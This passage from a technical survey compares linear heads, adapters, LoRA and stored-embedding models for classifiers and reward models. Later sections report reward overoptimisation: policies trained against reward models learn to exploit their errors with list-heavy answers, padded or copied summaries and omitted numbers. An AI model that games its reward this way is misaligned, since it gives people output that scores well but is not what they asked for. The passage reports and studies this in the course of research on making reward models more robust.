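| Food101 | 73.0% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Average | 76.8% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

Adapters beat head-only training in all 15 combinations of dataset and backbone, by an average of 14.7 points. The gain is larger when the pretrained features suit the task less well. It was 41.5 points on house numbers, which look little like ImageNet photographs, and 1.5 points on pets. Without the house numbers, the average gain falls to about 8 points.

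The comparison with full fine-tuning is less reliable. Adapters scored higher in nine combinations, tied in one and scored lower in five, but Khazem used a learning rate of 0.001 for every method. Steitz and Roth used the same rate for adapters and found that full fine-tuning worked better at 0.0001. The fully fine-tuned 86-million-weight backbone also scored lower on CIFAR-10 than the 5-million-weight one (95.3% against 96.7%), which is another sign of a poor setting.

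Adapters still did best when Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned the learning rate and other settings in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. On VTAB-1k, a linear head averaged 61.9%, full fine-tuning 70.0% and Houlsby adapters 77.2%. On dSpr-Loc, the shape-locating task on which Head2Toe failed, the three scored 16.2%, 68.5% and 84.4%. Adapters also did best on CIFAR-100, where full fine-tuning scored 62.4%, below the linear head's 78.1%. Mai and colleagues conclude that adapters and similar methods can learn new features while their small size limits overfitting.

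They also trained CLIP on 100 photographs per ImageNet category. Adapters and full fine-tuning both reached 75.0% on ordinary test photographs, but on four shifted test sets adapters averaged 56.9% and full fine-tuning 42.5%. When they averaged the fully fine-tuned weights with the original ones, the resulting model scored higher than adapters on both kinds of test, so the advantage is not specific to freezing.

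A low head-only score may also mean that the head is too simple. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the multimodal model Qwen3-Omni to predict brain activity in people watching videos. A linear readout on the frozen model reached a correlation of 0.291 with the recordings, and full fine-tuning raised this to 0.323. An attention-based readout on the frozen model reached 0.312, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Adapters inside the backbone also improved on the frozen model.

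### The limits of AdapterTune's linear theory

Khazem offers a theory of how large m should be. It assumes that the ideal change to a layer's features is a matrix Δ, so that h becomes h + Δh. Ignoring the nonlinearity, an adapter can only add a matrix of rank m or less. The best such matrix keeps the m largest singular values of Δ, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, and loses the rest:

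average squared error ≤ B² · (sum of the squared singular values after the m-th)

Here B is the largest length of h. If the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the square root of that sum is 4.6 for m = 1, 2.2 for m = 2 and 1 for m = 3. Each increase in m therefore helps less than the one before, while the error from limited training data grows in proportion to √m.

The main test of this prediction is weak. On CIFAR-10 with the 22-million-weight backbone, accuracy was 97.56%, 97.61%, 97.75% and 97.85% for m = 8, 16, 32 and 64. If the singular values shrink at the rate Khazem assumes, each doubling should help less than the one before, but the gains were 0.05, 0.14 and 0.10 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The results on house numbers support the prediction better. With the same backbone, raising m from 16 to 64 closed roughly half the gap to full fine-tuning, as expected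 if that task needs a change of higher rank.

Khazem acknowledges that real feature changes are nonlinear, that some tasks may have no good low-rank solution, and that the theory treats each layer separately even though each adapter changes the next one's input. The linear assumption also leaves out much of what makes adapters useful. Ignoring the final normalisation, a linear head could completely absorb Δ in the last layer, so the theory cannot explain why an adapter there would beat head-only training. Since nobody knows the singular values of Δ before training, developers still have to choose m by trial and error.

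## LoRA, and reward models trained with it

Khazem's theory treats an adapter as a low-rank matrix and leaves out its nonlinearity. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, has no nonlinearity. It only adds a low-rank matrix to the network's existing weights, so the finished network has the same shape and speed as the original.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Each layer of a transformer multiplies its input x by several weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and uses this one in its place:

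W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. Training adjusts only A and B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 weights each and 65,536 together, or 0.39% as many as W.

The product BA has the same shape as W, but its entries can't vary freely. Suppose r = 1, A is the row (1, 2) and B is the column (3, 1). Then BA has the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), both multiples of A. Multiplying x by BA computes x₁ + 2x₂, then adds three times that number to the first output and the number itself to the second. A rank-r update can therefore compute only r combinations of the inputs, and it adds each one to the output along a single direction. An adapter does much the same, but with a nonlinear function between its two matrices.

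Hu and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly needs low-rank changes to the weights. *LoRA* reports that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, where the full rank can be 12,288. It also compares LoRA with Houlsby adapters on GLUE, using RoBERTa-large and 0.8 million trained weights for each method. LoRA averaged 88.6 and the adapters 86.4. Most of that gap comes from RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and RTE scores varied a lot between runs.

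### The first steps of training

A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. BA is then zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W', the chain rule gives

- gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ
- gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

Because B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at the first step, and only B changes. A starts to change at the second step.

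A network with one weight shows the effect. Let W = 1, A = 0.5, B = 0 and α/r = 1, and let the loss be (W' − 2)². The gradient is −1 for B and 0 for A. A step of size 0.1 raises B to 0.1, so W' becomes 1.05. At the next step the gradient for A is −0.19, and both A and B change. With the same step size, the first step of full fine-tuning would have raised W from 1 to 1.2, four times the change from LoRA's first step. LoRA can need a higher learning rate simply because its updates pass through A and B.

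The factor 1/r keeps the rank from changing the size of the early updates. BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices with the same expected first update, so dividing by r keeps the expected size of their combined update the same at any rank. Without this factor, developers have to retune when they change the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that with a constant multiplier, the best learning rate falls as the rank rises.

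### Merging

After training, a developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once, store the result in place of W and discard A and B. A developer who keeps A and B can later subtract (α/r)BA to recover W, apart from rounding error. An adapter can't be merged this way because its nonlinearity prevents it from being reduced to a single matrix.

Merging makes sense for a single reward model. With many reward models, it is better to keep A and B separate so that all the models can share one copy of the frozen weights, though this adds a little computation for every input.

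### How LoRA compares with full fine-tuning

Early comparisons often favoured full fine-tuning on hard tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of raw text. At ranks 16 and 64, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on both kinds of data. At rank 256, it matched full fine-tuning only on the prompt-response pairs.

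Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) examines when the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappears. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on Tulu3, a dataset of instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. It varied the rank from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for each condition, and measured the loss instead of scoring generated answers.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Low-rank LoRA followed it too at first, then began to learn more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the slowdown to the added weights running out of capacity. The loss keeps falling after that point, but each further example lowers it by less. The lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule for avoiding this in supervised training, which is to have at least as many LoRA weights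 as there are tokens in the training responses.

Each LoRA step also needs only about two-thirds of the arithmetic, so equal progress per step means less computation overall.

### The learning rate

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a ratio of around 15, because B starts at zero and A has little effect until B has grown. The company has no theory that predicts the tenfold ratio. It tried to derive the ratio, but its result depends on the model's width, which the measurements contradict.

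A developer who reuses the learning rate from full fine-tuning may therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA is less accurate. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested this with two 400-million-weight models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, repeating most conditions with 15 random seeds. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA. For one of the models, an encoder, they then used the same search to choose a learning rate for each method, and the two methods were equivalent within a margin fixed in advance. This test is closer to reward modelling than most comparisons, because some of the models had a newly added classification head.

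Learning rates also explain many of the gains reported for variants of LoRA. One variant, DoRA, separates the length of each weight vector from its direction, trains the length directly and changes the direction with LoRA. Another variant adjusts the optimizer's running averages to imitate full fine-tuning. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026), which introduced this method, reports that it consistently beats standard LoRA-style methods.

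In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) retested nine variants, including these two, tuning the learning rate for each. Every variant's best result was within 1 to 2% of plain LoRA's. Of 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. The best rate was generally lower for variants with a larger maximum curvature at the start of training, just as curvature limits the step size for a linear head. PiSSA, which initializes A and B from the largest components of W, needed a rate about a tenth of plain LoRA's.

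*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a language model on scores from AI judges, using three versions of the reward. Full fine-tuning reached 0.296, 0.317 and 0.330, while rank-32 LoRA reached 0.295 with all three. The paper suggests that LoRA lacked the capacity to benefit from the better rewards. That explanation seems inconsistent with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. An unsuitable learning rate could also produce three identical scores.

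### Which layers, and how large a batch

*LoRA* changed only the attention matrices, and many later projects copied this choice. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only LoRA learns more slowly than LoRA on the feed-forward layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 LoRA on the attention layers has 0.25 billion weights but did worse than rank-128 LoRA on the feed-forward layers, which has 0.24 billion. Applying LoRA to both brought no further gain over the feed-forward layers alone. The company tentatively suggests that the feed-forward layers most influence how a small training step changes the output because they contain most of the network's weights.

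LoRA also tolerated large batches less well. In a test on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, its loss fell further behind that of full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab thinks the likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices. Writing c for α/r, we can see how this changes a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η:

- full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG
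- LoRA changes W' by about −ηc²(G AᵀA + B Bᵀ G)

The LoRA step depends on the current values of A and B as well as on the gradient. The formula for the step also leaves out a term in η², which matters more when steps are large. With larger batches, training takes fewer steps over the same data, so each step must be larger, and A and B adjust to each other fewer times. The formula makes this explanation plausible, but nobody has isolated the cause in an experiment.

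Training for fewer steps is harmful in itself. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), plain LoRA's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.7% to 65.3% when the batch size rose to 256, and the paper attributes the drop to fewer steps. Fewer steps can't fully explain Thinking Machines Lab's result, because full fine-tuning took equally few steps there.

In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) retuned the learning rate for every batch size and still found that accuracy varied by more than 10 points across sizes, with the best result at an intermediate size. The best size depended on the amount of training data but hardly on the rank or model size. A developer can therefore search for it with a small model and a low rank, as long as the search uses the full dataset.

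### Equal accuracy from different weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different networks even when they perform equally well on the task. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared weight matrices before and after training. They decomposed each matrix into singular vectors, the directions along which it acts, ordered by how strongly it acts along each.

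After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong direction closely matched one from the original matrix. LoRA often added strong directions that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. An intruder dimension can still be a mixture of the original directions. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

Intruder dimensions appeared in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256. They were absent from a LLaMA2-7B model trained at rank 2,048.

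Intruder dimensions are associated with forgetting, which the study measures for RoBERTa as the loss on a sample of pretraining text. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with this loss and no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When they instead shrank original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. The intruder dimensions were evidently larger than the new task required.

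LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning in most of these comparisons, even when both were equally accurate on the new task. It caused more when the learning rate was very high, and when researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged the LoRA weights into the network after each one. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* reports the opposite for training on tasks in turn, so the result probably depends on details such as the merging.

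A reward model never has to write text, so some forgetting may do no harm. But it must score responses unlike those in its training pairs, and the damaged knowledge might matter for those responses. A developer who updates a reward model every few weeks can keep the damage from accumulating by training a new pair of matrices on the original backbone each time.

### Does LoRA training reach a good solution?

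Unlike fitting a linear head, LoRA training is not a convex problem, so it could end at a poor local minimum. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, prove a weaker guarantee under three main assumptions:

- Full fine-tuning, with a suitable penalty, has a best solution that changes the weights by a matrix of low rank r*.
- LoRA's rank r is at least r*.
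- Near that solution, the loss curves upwards by at least m and at most M, as measured along low-rank changes.

The theorem concerns points near the best solution where the gradient is zero and the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent normally ends up at such points. If M is less than 2m, they are all global minima. Otherwise, each is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses all r available directions and lies far from the best one. Kim and colleagues say the bad solutions fail "loudly", because a developer could notice the unusually large update.

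The penalty in the first assumption comes from weight decay on A and B. For single numbers a and b with product x, the smallest value of (a² + b²)/2 is |x|, so a squared penalty on the two factors acts like a lasso penalty on their product. For matrices, it acts on the product's singular values and pushes the weaker ones to zero, much as Head2Toe's penalty removes weak features. The assumption depends heavily on this effect. When Kim and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the solution had rank 749 without weight decay and rank 3 with a weight decay of 0.01. They also prove a version of the theorem for solutions that are only approximately low-rank.

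They estimated the curvature bounds on the same task by random sampling.

| LoRA rank | Estimated M/m | Weakest direction of a bad solution, relative to its r*-th strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | at least 25% |
| 16 | 18.7 | at least 11% |
| 32 | 320.8 | at least 0.6% |
| 64 | the assumption fails | no guarantee |

The last column follows from the theorem, which gives a minimum of 2m/M. At rank 8 a bad solution must be easy to notice, but at rank 32 the theorem hardly restricts it. Random sampling tends to miss the most extreme curvatures, so the true ratios are probably higher.

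In practice, LoRA's usual starting point seems to be enough to avoid bad solutions. With B at zero, training starts at the pretrained weights, close to where a small update would end, and in the experiments this led to a good solution. Kim and colleagues reached a bad solution only when they started with large random values in both matrices. As predicted, that solution had high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy.

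Dayi and Chen (2025), in *Low-rank fine-tuning lies between lazy training and feature learning*, prove full convergence in a simpler setting. The network has two layers, and the correct answers come from the same network with a rank-one change to its weights. The number of steps gradient descent needs to find this change is proportional to the input dimension times a polynomial in the number of neurons. Learning the same function from scratch can take far more steps.

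These results are about reaching a low training loss, so they don't guarantee that a reward model will rank new responses correctly.

### Reward models trained with LoRA

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on reward models. They added LoRA to the attention matrices of Google's PaLM 2 models and trained less than 0.1% of the weights. The table gives accuracy for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three sizes they trained. The harmlessness and summarisation tasks use standard preference datasets, the helpfulness task uses preferences from Reddit, and the last task is judging actions on a phone screen.

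| Training method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation | Phone actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |

Rank 4 matches full fine-tuning on average, and rank 1 scores 1.7 points lower. The study's main comparison mostly uses the rank-4 results, which makes LoRA look a little better than it should, because rank 16 did worse than rank 4 on three of the four tasks for no obvious reason. Differences of a point or two here are probably noise.

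The small effect of rank is to be expected, because the training data contain little information compared with what LoRA's weights can store. Thinking Machines Lab makes this argument for reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a problem yields roughly one bit, namely whether the answer was right. Its training run on mathematics problems supplied about 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so even rank 1 should have ample capacity for the 95,017 pairs that Wang and colleagues used to adapt their backbone before fitting linear heads. Ample capacity doesn't guarantee that a rank-1 change can express what the model should learn from the labels, but Sidahmed and colleagues' results suggest that it nearly can.

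Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as the backbone grows. Their figures support this for harmlessness and summarisation. For helpfulness, LoRA's shortfall at rank 4 shrank from 2.4 points on the smallest model to 1.0 on the largest, but at rank 8 it grew from 0.9 to 1.6 points. The trend was the opposite for phone actions, where LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the smallest model and trailed it by 0.9 to 2.3 points on the largest.

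On the four tasks in the table, training a reward model with LoRA took 43 to 56% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and ran 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. On a task with images, which used a Gemini model, it took 74% of the memory and ran 1.15 times as fast. Saving a third of the arithmetic can account for a speed-up of at most 1.5 times, so anything beyond that must have another source, perhaps not having to update billions of weights and their optimizer state.

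The researchers also trained policies with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, using the same reward model for both. A larger language model judged the results. The LoRA policies gave harmless answers 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the fully fine-tuned ones, and won 61.3% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 63.0%. LoRA's memory savings were smaller here, at 20 to 27%, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating and scoring responses.

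More recent reward models often put LoRA on every linear layer, as Thinking Machines Lab recommends. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) describes one such model, which scores an agent's progress in text-based games and online shopping. The model adds a scalar head to Qwen2.5-1.5B, uses LoRA with rank 16 and α = 32, and is trained on 175,000 preference pairs. Its developers chose LoRA partly to limit forgetting.

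Noisy labels might affect LoRA and full fine-tuning differently. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the loss on individual training examples, each labelled by several people. On examples the labellers disagreed about, the loss rose during LoRA training but fell during full fine-tuning. If the same happens with preference pairs, LoRA would be less likely to memorise arbitrary judgments, but it might also fail to learn a minority's consistent preferences.

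### TinyRM

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) combined low-rank training with very small backbones. Its TinyRM models use ModernBERT, an encoder with 150 or 400 million weights. Unlike the language models behind most reward models, an encoder processes each token using the tokens after it as well as those before it.

Pan first tried the usual design, a classification head on pooled hidden states, but it performed poorly. A fill-in-the-blank format worked much better. The model is given an instruction, two responses and then a sentence saying that the better option is choice number "blank", and it predicts the missing number. Pan froze some of the lower layers and tried both DoRA and full-rank training on the rest. Separate models specialised in chat, reasoning and safety.

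The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs.

| Model | Weights | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| TinyRM, one model for everything | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| TinyRM, three smaller specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
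| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

On reasoning, the 400-million-weight specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size. The best reasoning models used DoRA, which Pan reports gave a significant gain over full-rank training on these tasks. Pan takes this as a sign that the pretrained encoder already had much of the needed ability and that light training was enough to bring it out.

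The comparison with the large model isn't quite fair, as Pan acknowledges. TinyRM takes both responses as input at once, while reward models on RewardBench normally score each response separately. Having both in the input makes the one difference that matters, such as a changed line of code, easier to detect. Because it compares pairs, TinyRM doesn't score individual responses, so best-of-N would need a series of comparisons. Using the specialists also requires knowing a prompt's domain, and the single model for all domains did 10.8 points worse overall.

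Pan didn't test DoRA, layer freezing and the prompt format separately, so the results show that a small encoder can judge reasoning well, but not how much of that is due to low-rank training.

### What each method can change

A linear head on a frozen backbone can only reweight the features of one layer. Head2Toe gives the head more features to choose from, but the head can still only take weighted sums of what the backbone already computes.

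Adapters and LoRA can both create new features. An adapter adds its own nonlinear units, while LoRA has to use those already in the network. In the earlier example, the reward model has to check whether a response's length matches the request, with l = 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and q = 1 for a request for detail and −1 for brevity. If a feed-forward layer has two unused ReLU units, a rank-one change to its input matrix can make them compute ReLU(l + q) and ReLU(−l − q). A rank-one change to its output matrix can then add both results to a spare coordinate, which rises by 2 when the length matches the request and otherwise stays the same. An adapter with m = 2 produces the same feature.

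LoRA needs a nonlinear step after the matrix it changes. If it changed the last matrix before a linear head, it would add nothing, because a linear head applied directly to the matrix's inputs could give the same scores. The same is true of an adapter without its nonlinearity.

| Method | What training changes | Main limit | Convex problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | Weights on one layer's features | Weighted sums of those features | Yes |
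| Head2Toe | Weights on features from every layer | Weighted sums of existing features | Yes, for a given set of features |
| Adapters | The features, through new nonlinear units | Number of units in each adapter | No |
| LoRA | The features, through changes to existing matrices | Rank of each change | No |

Adapters and LoRA become less limited as developers add trainable weights. *LoRA* points out that applying the method to every weight matrix, with a high enough rank, roughly recovers full fine-tuning. But *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments, accuracy on new data could fall once the rank passed a threshold that depends on the task.

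If B is zero, LoRA with a trained head is the same as head-only training. LoRA's lowest possible training loss is therefore no higher than that of head-only training, but its accuracy on new preference pairs can be higher or lower.

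## Reward models trained on stored embeddings without a GPU

Sun and colleagues compared a LoRA-trained reward model built on Google's Gemma-2B with small models that take Gemma-2B's stored hidden states, or embeddings, as input. They argue that researchers should do much more of their reward-model work on stored embeddings, so that people without GPUs can repeat it.

### The cost of one experiment and of many

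The workflow has four steps:

1. A language model (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B or LLaMA3-8B) writes 10 responses to each of 40,000 training prompts and 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.
2. Gemma-2B converts every prompt and response into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers store it.
3. A stronger reward model scores the responses. It stands in for human annotators, and its scores determine the preference pairs.
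4. A small model learns from the stored vectors and the pairs.

The small model is either a three-layer network with about 590,000 weights or a set of boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both are nonlinear, so they can combine information about the prompt with information about the response, but the convexity guarantees for a linear head don't apply.

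Trees don't fit easily into the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs one function to score both responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* instead splits each pair into two examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost". It trains an ordinary classifier on them and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward.

The table gives the time to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000.

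| Reward model | CPU | One V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on stored embeddings | 8 seconds | not reported |
| Three-layer network on stored embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma-2B with rank-8 LoRA | not reported | 4,755 seconds |

The network is 170 times as fast as LoRA, but its 28 seconds exclude the time needed to compute the embeddings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, which shares three authors with this study, reports that computing them took about 16 GPU hours for the 1.4 million responses in one setting. At that rate, the 28,000 responses in 14,000 pairs would take about 19 minutes. Stored embeddings are therefore only about four times as fast as LoRA for a single experiment, and the full saving comes when the same embeddings are reused.

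Evaluation benefits even more from reusing embeddings. Testing a reward model by best-of-500 on both datasets and all three response-writing models requires six million scores. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would take over 100 GPU hours with a two-billion-weight reward model, and the scoring would have to be repeated for every new reward model. With stored embeddings, scoring the million test responses in one setting usually takes less than a minute.

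They also point out that a deployed reward model could score responses with almost no extra computation by reusing the hidden states from generation. This works only if the model that generates the responses is also the reward model's backbone. In their experiments, Gemma-2B also embedded text generated by LLaMA3-8B, which requires a separate forward pass.

### Few labels, noisy labels and good labels

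The accuracy tests used Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. Sun and colleagues varied the number of training pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%.

The small models beat GPT-2 in every condition, and their results varied less from run to run. They did as well as or better than Gemma-2B with LoRA when labels were few or very noisy, and they kept up with it throughout on the harmless data. On the helpful data they fell behind, because the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

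This pattern is expected with frozen features. A model that can't change its features has fewer ways to fit wrong labels, but it stops improving once it has used the information they contain. Gemma-2B's embeddings probably already separate harmful answers from harmless ones fairly well, while helpfulness depends on details that pretraining was less likely to make easy to extract.

The type of small model also matters. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Bradley-Terry networks did better than win-or-lose classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less accuracy as label errors increased.

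Sun and colleagues acknowledge two objections to their proposal. Deep learning has usually succeeded by training the features and the output together, and computing costs keep falling, so the case for stored embeddings may not last.

### What a simulated annotator can show

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* describes how the simulated annotator makes mistakes. If two responses differ in true reward by Δr, the annotator picks the better one with probability

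P(correct) = σ(β|Δr|)

where β sets the annotator's skill. With β = 1, the annotator is right 55% of the time when the difference is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3. At β = 0 the labels are random.

Because the true scores are known, researchers can measure how well a reward model recovers the true order, not just how well it predicts noisy labels. They can also change the error rate while holding everything else fixed, which would be very hard with human labelers.

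But this formula is the Bradley-Terry model itself, with βr as the reward. The training loss therefore models the errors correctly, and because the errors are independent, they average out as pairs accumulate. Human labelers often err in the same direction. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The project's researchers blamed hurried labelers, who had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More labels of that kind would only have reinforced the copying.

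Sun and colleagues also tested error rates of only about 5% and 30%, which leaves out the range that seems most realistic. If the InstructGPT labelers judged independently, their 72.6% agreement implies that a given labeler departs from the majority view between 16% and 27% of the time. The results therefore don't show which method would do better on labels like these.

Another problem is that the final test measures agreement with the same neural network that annotated the data, so a small model could score well by learning that network's quirks. The study is good evidence about how frozen features respond to random noise, but weaker evidence about how well they would capture what people want.

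### Ensembles of cheap heads

When a head takes seconds to train, it is easy to train several and combine their scores to limit overoptimisation, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that ensembles of complete language models help limit overoptimisation, including when 25% of the labels are wrong, and that this benefit adds to that of using a larger reward model.

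Sun and colleagues repeated earlier work on reward model ensembles using stored embeddings, averaging the scores of ten tree-based models or ten networks. They covered two tasks, three models that generated responses, four noise levels and five dataset sizes, with five runs of each combination. Training all 12,000 reward models took 22 hours on one 128-core machine without a GPU. The ensembles did significantly better than single models. The gain was larger for trees and smaller when only about 5% of the labels were wrong.

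They attribute the improvement to more conservative scoring. But averaging isn't especially conservative, and a simpler explanation is that it cancels some of the noise each model has fitted. That would also explain why the gain is smaller with clean labels.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the members' errors are. Suppose each member's score has a random error with variance v, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k scores then has error variance

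v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Ten members reduce the variance to 0.1v when ρ = 0, but only to 0.91v when ρ = 0.9. When ρ = 0.9, the variance among the members' scores is only (1 − ρ)v = 0.1v, so using their disagreement to measure uncertainty underestimates the error variance about ninefold.

With a quadratic penalty, the loss for a linear head on a frozen backbone has one minimiser, so ten heads trained to convergence on the same pairs are identical, whatever their starting weights. Training each head on a different random sample of the pairs makes them differ. Another remedy is to penalise each head's distance from its own random starting weights instead of from zero, as *RewardUQ* (2026) does with small network heads. A linear head then keeps its random weights in any embedding direction where the two responses in each training pair never differ, so the heads disagree about new responses that do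 differ there.

### What a shared backbone costs

Resampling the pairs can't remove errors that come from the backbone. Gleave and Irving gave each member of an ensemble a new final layer and its own sample of the data, then fine-tuned all the weights from one pretrained model. The members' disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's error. Gleave and Irving suspected that starting from the same pretrained model made the members too similar.

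Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary validation pairs. But when one of them was used to pick the best of many responses, reward models from the same pretrained network scored that response higher than the others did, because they shared some of its mistakes.

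The difference carried over to best-of-N selection. In a test with three-billion-parameter reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, summaries selected with a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that shared a pretrained network and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretrained networks. Heads on one frozen backbone resemble the 87.3% case, and probably vary even less, since Eisenstein and colleagues trained each member's features separately.

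Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share of assistant answers written as lists to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. It also doubled the length of summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. All the members gave higher scores to these changes, so combining their scores did not expose the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

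LoRA is a compromise because each ensemble member can adjust the shared backbone slightly. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes of three designs. M is the number of weights in the backbone, L the number in a linear head, and A the number in a set of LoRA matrices.

| Ensemble of k members | Weights to store |
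|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| One backbone, k linear heads | M + kL |
| One backbone, k heads and k sets of LoRA matrices | M + kL + kA |

Both ensembles had three members and a seven-billion-parameter Llama backbone. Policies trained against the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of conversations with follow-up questions, and those trained against the linear heads scored 4.20. The standard errors were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference is only weak evidence that LoRA is better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backbone along with the linear heads instead of freezing it. They also did this before adding LoRA, because LoRA alone worked poorly on a backbone with no reward training.

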